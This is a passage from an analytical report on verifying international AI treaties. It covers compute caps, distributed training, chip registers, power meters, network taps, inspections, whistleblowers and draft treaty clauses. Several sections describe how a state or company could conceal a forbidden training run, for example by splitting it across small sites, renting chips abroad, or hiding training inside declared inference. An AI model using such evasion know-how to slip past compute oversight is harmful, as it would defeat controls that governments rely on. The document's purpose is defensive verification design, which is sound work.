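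A company with idle chips, however, has good reason to use them for something else. OpenAI could have used them to serve customers or to train smaller models, because the pause covered only the most capable ones. The site's heat and electricity use might then have stayed about the same. Any rhythm that training had produced on the grid before 20 September might have changed or disappeared. But the rhythm from the data centre in Virginia changed several times in a year for reasons that nobody outside ever learned, so a change on the right date would have only weakly supported OpenAI's account.

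Even a meter on the site could not have confirmed the whole pause. It might have shown that one large run had stopped or that another was still going, but not whether a model still in training was one of the "most capable", since that depends on which model the chips have loaded. Evaluation would have been even harder to rule out, because it is inference and looks like answering customers' questions.

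A treaty could make a pause easier to see by requiring the owner to switch off the chips at named sites. The verifier would then only have to check that those sites had gone cold. That would be an expensive way to provide evidence. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the 290,000 H100s in the worked example idle for eleven days would cost

290,000 × 24 × 11 × $2 ≈ $153 million

A company that had paused voluntarily would be unlikely to spend that much to convince a foreign government. A cold site in Texas also would not show whether the company had copied the unfinished model to another data centre and continued training it there.

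## Judging what is missed when training is split up or needs less compute

A verifier could overcome all these difficulties, know where every large data centre is and what its chips are computing, and still miss a forbidden training run. The developer might spread the run over many small sites, reach the same capability with too little computation to attract attention, or rent chips in another country.

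### Why training usually stays in one place

In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every batch, which can mean several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Cables inside a data centre can carry that much data, but home internet connections can't. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of a model with 671 billion parameters and connections that upload 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one set of corrections would take

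2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 700,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

The run would need about 235,000 of these exchanges, or roughly 5,000 years.

Developers avoid this by exchanging corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight. If the two reductions combined perfectly, the 5,000 years would shrink to about 15 months.

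Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. The machines that write the attempts hardly need to communicate with each other, and they can work from a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way on more than 800 nodes (separate computers or clusters). Writing the attempts took four times as much compute as learning from them.

The price of communicating less is that each operation achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites tests in which training at eight sites needed about 1.5 times as much compute as training at one. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, training at n sites multiplies the compute needed by

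1.5^(log n ÷ log 8)

For 10,000 sites, the formula gives about six. Nobody has tested it near that scale, so it is only a rough guide.

### What distributed runs have achieved

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, that was about a thousand times less compute than Grok 4's training used. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported a considerably larger run, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters. The model performed about as well as LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA models of similar size, which were trained in single clusters but were some way behind the frontier by then.

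Epoch AI had estimated that the network behind that run performed 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, the network would need 35 years to perform 10^27 operations, but only about two weeks to pass the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10^24.

A smaller run from July 2026 shows how ordinary the machines can be. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 330 nodes that joined and left over 40 days. Most were consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as one on H100s in a single place. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it used

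6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

About 19 H100s in one room could have done the same work in the same time. The run was still above the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, but a consumer graphics card is far too small to count as a cluster under the treaty.

Compute in distributed runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that volunteers could supply enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin's equipment, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI does not expect distributed runs to reach the frontier this decade.

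A government could divide its own chips among sites too small for satellites to recognise, rather than rely on volunteers. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. With H100s at 10-megawatt sites, the efficiency formula implies that a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about six sites and 41,000 chips in total. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 100 sites and 710,000 chips, nearly two and a half times as many as a single site would need. That is most of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could not trace to an owner.

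Splitting up a training run of 10^26 operations looks manageable for a rich state, but splitting up one of 10^27 would be a huge undertaking. This estimate assumes that the penalty measured at eight sites keeps growing at the same rate up to 100 sites, and a better method could reduce that penalty.

Splitting also matters when every site is large and easy to see. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish community projects from big companies that train one model across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, two sites that each contributed 6 × 10^26 FLOP to the same model would together exceed the cap, even though each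 would look legal on its own. The verifier would need to know which sites were working on the same model.

### Traffic between the sites

Sites that share a training run have to exchange data, and this traffic passes through cables outside the buildings. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in the traffic, but acknowledges that a competent adversary might defeat this monitoring. The INTELLECT-1 run in 2024 had a fairly distinctive pattern. Its nodes worked on their own for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for seven.

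The volume of traffic can be surprisingly small. If each batch takes ten seconds, exchanging the 700 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 350 billion parameters after every batch means sending 70 gigabytes a second. If the sites exchange data only every 500 batches and use half a byte per number instead of two, the average falls to

175 gigabytes ÷ 5,000 seconds = 35 megabytes a second

That is roughly what a dozen households use to stream films in high resolution. To save time, some newer methods also send the data in a steady flow while the chips are working, which makes the pattern less distinctive.

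A foreign verifier also has the problem that the internet providers are in the monitored state. They could help their government catch a company breaking its rules, but they would be very unlikely to report the government's own secret programme to a rival.

Splitting a training run doesn't hide the purchase of the chips, and it probably involves more people. Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers to reveal large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres, but they say it is unclear how well this would work because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

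### The same capability for less compute

A limit on training compute restrains capability only while capable models need a lot of compute. Better data and training methods keep reducing how much they need. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a standard multiple-choice exam.

Researchers disagree widely about the speed of this progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate, a sixtyfold fall each year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually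 be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also drafted the superintelligence treaty.

The estimates differ so much because there are few models to compare. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and capability tests soon become too easy to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar capability and found reductions from twofold to four-hundredfold. The median was about tenfold a year, but the paper describes the method as "quite unreliable".

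To see what these rates would mean for a treaty, take a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = 10^27 × 2^(−t/h)

It falls below a threshold T after

t = h × log₂(10^27 ÷ T)

If the compute needed to reach the capability halves every eight months, it falls below a cap of 10^26 FLOP after 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months, in March 2029. From then on, a developer could reach the capability without breaking the treaty. By July 2030, doing so would take only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which a 10-megawatt site with H100s could perform in 100 days. Satellites could not be relied on to find a site that small.

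The table gives the waiting time at four different rates:

| Basis for the rate | Halving time | Below 10^26 | Below 2.5 × 10^25 | Below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's small-scale tests | 13 months | 3.6 years | 5.8 years | 10.9 years |
| Older estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3 years |
| MIRI's estimate | 2 months | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

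The slowest rate, a little under twofold a year, comes from an experiment in Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over the six years. The experiment covered only pretraining and left out whatever companies had kept secret.

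Small runs may also benefit less than large ones from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use. It cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If later improvements followed the same pattern, a cheat confined to small runs would gain less from them than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments behind this result used no more than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of even the draft treaty's limit.

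A treaty could lower its compute threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. By Epoch AI's best guess, negotiators would have to cut the threshold tenfold every year to keep the same capability out of reach. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary compute shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. They expect tracking new chips to remain more effective, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips.

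The alternative is to restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including some for detecting covert projects. But a small team can do much of this research on few chips, so it would be even harder to detect from outside than a training run.

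### What OpenAI's loss curve adds

The sharp improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity since early 2026 could mean that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has begun to fall faster. But the scores Cotra and Denain analysed do not show whether the improvement came from better methods or bigger runs. A verifier could look for the extra power and chips that bigger runs need, but would have nothing to detect if better methods were responsible.

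gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that publicly known facts explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made use of computing power it already had. On this account, the recent pace should not last. It would be little comfort to a verifier, though, because it would also mean that a developer can save up improvements and release them within a few months, faster than an annual treaty review could respond.

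The scores may be unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on, and that the scores may not account for a change in how its models split text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also scored almost the same, despite being released nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, so most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. The curve is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the compute needed for a particular capability falls.

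### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can save a great deal of compute because the new model learns from good answers instead of learning everything from raw text. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute.

The same saving on a run of 10^27 FLOP would reduce it to 3 × 10^25, and its power from 400 megawatts to 12. That figure is not a reliable guide for a frontier model, because DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by today's standards. Distillation also needs a teacher, and helps a developer catch up more than it helps one take the lead. A treaty that stopped all frontier training would stop the supply of better teachers, but the existing ones would remain. Querying them is inference, which most proposals would leave legal.

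### Why a bomb test was easier to watch for

A nuclear explosion needs enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, and the amount depends on physics that has not changed since 1945. States could carry out experiments too small for others to detect, but designers learned much less from these than from a full explosion. They also could not learn the same things by splitting a 20-kiloton test into a hundred tiny explosions.

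The detectors could therefore improve while the explosions stayed about the same size. Acoustic stations that picked up weak signals from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 would have had a better chance of detecting a similar bomb ten years later. With AI, sensors have to improve just to remain able to detect training runs that produce the same capability. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in a year, chips of the same type can produce it with a tenth of the power or in a tenth of the time.

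### Renting the chips abroad

A developer can also train on someone else's machines in another country. The verifier can see the data centre and may know that it is training a large model, but cannot tell who the customer is by looking at the building. If the treaty binds the customer's government and not the host's, a forbidden run may look like a legal one.

Few treaty proposals deal with this. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would make cloud companies check who their customers are, and another would restrict access to cloud computing for states outside the agreement. The remaining five include neither measure.

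Cloud companies at least know how much each customer spends. A bill of $1.4 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP would make the renter one of the largest customers of almost any provider. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, an unremarkable sum for a big company. If the customer used several providers, each would have only part of the evidence, and someone would have to combine their records.

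The host government can hand over those records without asking the monitored state, so training on rented computers abroad is easier to check than training at home, provided the host is willing. Relying on these records also favours the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and can demand records from its own cloud companies. China would have to trust those records or spy on the companies. When Britain tested atomic bombs in Australia and Nevada, its hosts inevitably knew what it was doing, but a cloud company may not know what its customer is training.

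Barnett recommends that governments steer small buyers towards renting, because this keeps the chips in a few large data centres that are easy to track. That seems sensible, but it makes the verifier more dependent on what the cloud companies record about their customers.

### Whether incomplete monitoring can still deter

A verifier does not have to catch every violation to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what a state gains from cheating successfully, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of getting caught. Cheating pays on average only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so the verifier can deter it when

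p > G ÷ (G + L)

A 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state if getting caught would hurt it four times as much as success would help. The chance has to be 80 per cent if the benefit of success is four times the harm of getting caught. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage might value success that highly.

The penalty also has to be credible. Barnett writes that states must believe others will detect violations and respond, in extreme cases by force. He expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies to be worried enough to enforce the rule on other states. That is plausible, but no AI treaty has tested it.

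The case for deterrence is strongest for very large runs. A state that split up a run of 10^27 FLOP would need hundreds of thousands of extra chips, and would have to buy them without anyone noticing. It would also need researchers from a small and well-known group, whom Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit in secret. If each of 500 people involved had a one in a thousand chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

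1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent

The risk figure for each person is invented, and people at a small site might not know what the chips were for. The calculation still shows why team size matters so much. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make the team smaller.

The case is much weaker for smaller runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP fits at one modest site, costs about as much to rent as an office building, and may need few people. The inefficiency of splitting a run also doesn't deter developers for long. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, that decline offsets a 2.5-fold penalty in about five months, or in about ten months at the older estimate.

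Supporters of monitoring also argue that evasion would leave a cheat behind the frontier, which holds if everyone else is still advancing, as commercial developers are now. Under a pause, the others have stopped, so a state that takes two years over a run instead of one can still finish with the best model in the world. But a slower run gives the verifier more time to find it. For the team of 500, a second year would raise the chance of a leak from 39 to 63 per cent.

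## Adding checks that need the monitored state's consent

With more time and better sensors, remote monitoring would find more suspicious sites, but somebody would still have to go inside to learn what the chips were computing. Its main use is therefore to help inspectors decide where to go. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 large sites were in breach. Inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 5. If they picked their 20 from the 54 sites that the imaginary remote test flagged, the chance would be close to 90 per cent.

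The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already works in roughly this way. Wasil and colleagues report that it routinely uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. Most proposals for AI also combine satellites with inspections. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would use satellites and seven would put inspectors on site.

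The main consent-based checks establish different things, and each exposes something that the monitored state may want to keep secret:

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and production tracking | How many chips a state has and where they should be | Record-keeping could start now | Suppliers, and the size and location of the state's computing power |
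| Inspection | What hardware is in a building | Ready | Site layout and security |
| Devices that record or limit what chips do | Whether the chips do only what the operator declares | Designs and early prototypes | Potentially everything on the chips, unless the device is carefully restricted |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether a piece of work happened as described | Laboratory methods, but no facility that rival states both trust | Code, data and models |
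| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Hidden sites and the purpose of a run | Ready | Anything the staff know |

### Counting chips

A chip register works like a stock count. Over any period,

missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips counted at the end

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, but they have to allow for measurement errors and for material stuck in pipes. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, so a well-kept register should balance exactly.

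The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could falsely report working chips as scrapped.

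New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Older chips are harder to follow. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI had not traced to a particular company, about 1.1 million were attributed to China and the rest to a mix of small firms and unknown owners.

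Smuggling can leave the paperwork looking complete. A chip smuggled to China through Malaysia might appear in the records as an ordinary sale to a Malaysian buyer. Inspectors would discover that it was missing only by going to the buyer's address and counting the chips there.

Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the servers time its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

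distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. This check reveals only the chip's rough location, so it is less intrusive than a visit. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think the method would probably need more secure chips.

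### Letting inspectors in

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites between visits with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals.

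In 2023, Mauricio Baker, who led the six-layer proposal, studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. To prepare, governments would need ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. Three years later, researchers have designed and partly tested some of those methods, but no group of rival governments has set up the basic inspection system.

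The nuclear comparison works better for counting equipment than for finding out how it was used. An inspector who swabs surfaces in a nuclear plant may pick up particles that reveal what the plant processed years ago, but a chip used to train a forbidden model keeps no such trace once the operator has cleared its memory.

Inspectors could also stay outside the site, as they did under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It let inspectors monitor the exit of a former missile factory for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying departing vehicles. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count racks of chips going in and out, but they would miss a finished model, which can be sent over a network or carried out on a small storage device.

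### Recording or limiting what the chips do

Many current designs go back to a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could later check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against that record. Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile chips without the recording software.

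The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. So a developer can hand over hashes without revealing the model, but cannot change the records afterwards without someone noticing.

The difficulty is that both sides have to trust the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to check the AI chip's work and sealing both in a secure enclosure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips and thought they would most likely take another two to five years.

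Some of the 2026 work avoids the problem by putting the equipment outside the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaking out. The verifier can later pick k records at random and demand that the operator submit the originals to a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

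1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, a verifier that makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret training from leaving the building, but it would not stop the training itself.

Nobody has reported building the gateway, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Recording the traffic between chips would reveal more, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether the light signal would need amplifying after it is split and how quickly factories could make the equipment.

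A simpler approach is to restrict the cables. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow link to everything else. Suppose each chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second while running a model with 350 billion parameters, which needs about 7 × 10^11 operations per token. The group then writes

128 × 10^14 ÷ (7 × 10^11) ≈ 18,000 tokens a second

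Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so the group needs to send out only about 3.7 megabytes a second. If its output were limited to that speed, one 700-gigabyte set of training corrections would take more than two days to leave the group, far too slow for ordinary training. The methods for training across distant sites would cut the delay to about 13 hours and need far fewer exchanges, so the limit would be less of an obstacle to a developer who used them.

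*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which limits of this kind separated training from inference. The engineering company Amodo has also built a prototype. The main attraction for the monitored state is that inspectors would not need to see any code.

### Re-running a sample

A verifier who has hashes still needs to know whether the records behind them are true, and can check by repeating a small part of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a training run into blocks and records the model's state at the start and end of each. The verifier can then recompute any block separately and compare the result with the record. The two will rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance.

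That method lets customers check a company they have hired. Rival states would find it harder to use, because the checking computer needs the developer's real code, data and model. The developer must be sure that the computer will not leak them, and the verifier must be sure that it has not been rigged to approve everything. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include re-running.

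But it could make other evidence much more useful. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work a power meter could rule out on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, the readings left room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so they ruled out nothing useful. An operator who made the hidden work match the declared work's energy use could conceal at least 41 per cent of capacity. The figure fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could also re-run the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions considered.

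If a site could perform 10^27 operations in a year, 5.9 per cent of that would be about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below a cap of 10^26 but about 60 times the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses supply-current measurements from a newer chip, the H200, including recordings in which training is hidden inside work declared as inference.

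### Asking the staff

People can reveal sites that have no devices. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation, governments could not retaliate, and other states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but the researcher might not say much with an official in the room.

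Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could stop its staff from contacting a verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. They also point to the rewards that American financial regulators pay. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Someone inside a secret state project would take a much greater risk, and would have to leave the country to use the money.

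Interviews also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. A researcher may know about new training methods or military work, and a foreign official could use the meeting to recruit them as a spy.

### How the six layers fit together

Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent and think that any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. A tap or a meter could do that only if something else, such as chip tracking, ensured that every chip was connected to one.

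The value of having several layers is that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, six layers would expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98 per cent

At a secret site with no special chips, taps or meters, only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence would work, and the probability of detection would fall to 88 per cent. It would fall further if the layers tended to fail together. For example, a government that frightened its researchers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

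Baker and colleagues think that the staff and intelligence layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the other three layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart, whose survey was released more widely in June 2025, agree that most of the methods they cover need years of research. They are more confident than Baker and colleagues about interviews and whistleblowers, which they call likely to be effective. They also argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors can stay in the building if no trustworthy monitoring device exists.

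*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. That investment has hardly begun. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes engineers still planning small demonstrations. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues also called for more research and testing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements.

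### An undeclared site of 100 megawatts

Suppose a treaty requires states to register every AI site above 10 megawatts and forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A satellite image shows a building with enough cooling for 100 megawatts, and the site is not on the register.

At this stage the verifier may have found a large undeclared facility that looks like a data centre. It could be a bitcoin mine or a building full of ordinary servers, neither of which would have to be registered. But if the site is full of H100s, it has about 71,000 of them and could finish a forbidden run in about 40 days, so the verifier cannot take months to work out what is inside.

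The verifier then checks the chip records and finds no deliveries to that address. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a site without AI chips would not appear in the records either. The national total is more informative. If 80,000 chips that entered the country are missing from the register, the verifier may conclude that the state has chips it has not explained, roughly enough to fill the building, though they could be somewhere else.

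One can put rough numbers on the suspicion with a standard rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

Suppose one in ten such buildings hides an AI cluster, so the odds that a given building does are 1 to 9. If a gap this large would appear in 90 per cent of buildings that hide a cluster and 30 per cent of those that don't, finding one raises the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show why the verifier should ask for an inspection and not yet make an accusation.

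Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the verifier, a council could order an inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI treaty between two rivals could give each a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not veto.

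If the treaty requires a state to admit inspectors and the state refuses, the verifier may conclude that it has broken the treaty. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding something worse. That presumption has a mixed record. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, and it later built bombs. Iraq obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, but after the 2003 invasion nobody found the weapons stockpiles that the American and British governments had expected.

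If 90 per cent of guilty states and 20 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the odds that the site hides an AI cluster to 3 to 2, or a 60 per cent chance. This would justify pressure but be a poor basis for an attack. The verifier could ask the state to switch off the site while they negotiated, and an infrared satellite could help check that it had cooled.

If the state lets inspectors in, they can determine whether the building holds unregistered AI chips. Seventy-one thousand H100s would fill nearly 9,000 eight-chip servers, far too many to remove unnoticed in 24 hours with people watching the gate. If the inspectors find AI chips, the state has broken its duty to register them. If they find a bitcoin mine, the building is cleared, but the 80,000 chips are still missing.

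The inspectors still would not know whether the site had broken the training cap. The operator could have deleted the model and the logs within minutes, and an undeclared site would have had no taps or meters. Genuine electricity records could rule out a violation if they showed that the site had run for less than 16 days, because the chips could not have reached 10^26 operations in that time, even at their full 16-bit speed. In two months they could have, so the inspectors would need to interview the staff or recover copies of the files, and might never be certain.

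### Clauses that would help remote monitoring

Four clauses would make outside evidence more useful. In plain words, they might read:

1. No party will blind, jam, damage or otherwise obstruct a satellite or other lawful remote sensor that another party uses to check this treaty.
2. No party will hide AI chips, or their power and cooling equipment, to stop others from finding them. Parties may use ordinary roofs, and batteries that protect the grid. A party that puts a cluster underground, under water or on a military base must declare it.
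3. Each party will declare every AI site above 10 megawatts, with its boundaries, its maximum power, the number and type of its chips, and a plan of its outdoor cooling units, generators and substations. It will announce changes to this equipment before work begins.
4. Any party may bring an image or record to a permanent technical commission. The other party will answer within five days and, if the answer does not settle the matter, will admit inspectors.

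The third clause calls for details that a satellite can check directly. An analyst with the owner's plan only has to see whether the building has the declared 40 cooling units or, say, 60, instead of estimating the number of chips from a photograph.

Two existing drafts cover some of this ground:

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
|---|---|---|
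| No interference | Yes, in wording borrowed from the ABM Treaty | No |
| No deliberate concealment | Yes, and states may not split up clusters to avoid the rules | No |
| Declarations | Detailed lists of chips and locations, but no plan of outdoor equipment | Amount and location of large concentrations of hardware |
| Forum for disputes | A council, with a technical body and deadlines | Consultation between the parties, with an agency left to later talks |

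Scher and colleagues' version defines national technical means to include cyber capabilities, and forbids states to interfere with those means when others use them in accordance with international law. A state that caught foreign hackers in a data centre could therefore face a dispute over whether it was allowed to remove them. Limiting the clause to sensors outside the other party's territory and networks would avoid this problem.

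The forum would also have to deal with honest mistakes. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a hash can fail to match because of cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The treaty would soon collapse if the commission treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheats could pass off violations as faults if it excused them all. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what further evidence each kind of mismatch entitled them to see.

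In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Either government could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious building, but nothing obliges the other to answer with evidence.

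### Sovereignty, secrets and satellites

Governments may object that foreign inspectors violate their sovereignty. The usual reply is that signing a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty, and gives the state the same right to inspect its rival. This answers the legal objection but does not resolve the military concern, since armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on automatic equipment. This is sensible, but it would weaken inspection where a government could most easily hide a training run, and the automatic equipment is not ready.

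Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets too. Under the same draft, a developer would have to show officials all its training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and provide copies of the model on request. The draft contains a promise to protect commercial secrets, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company would in effect be showing its work to the governments of its largest foreign competitors.

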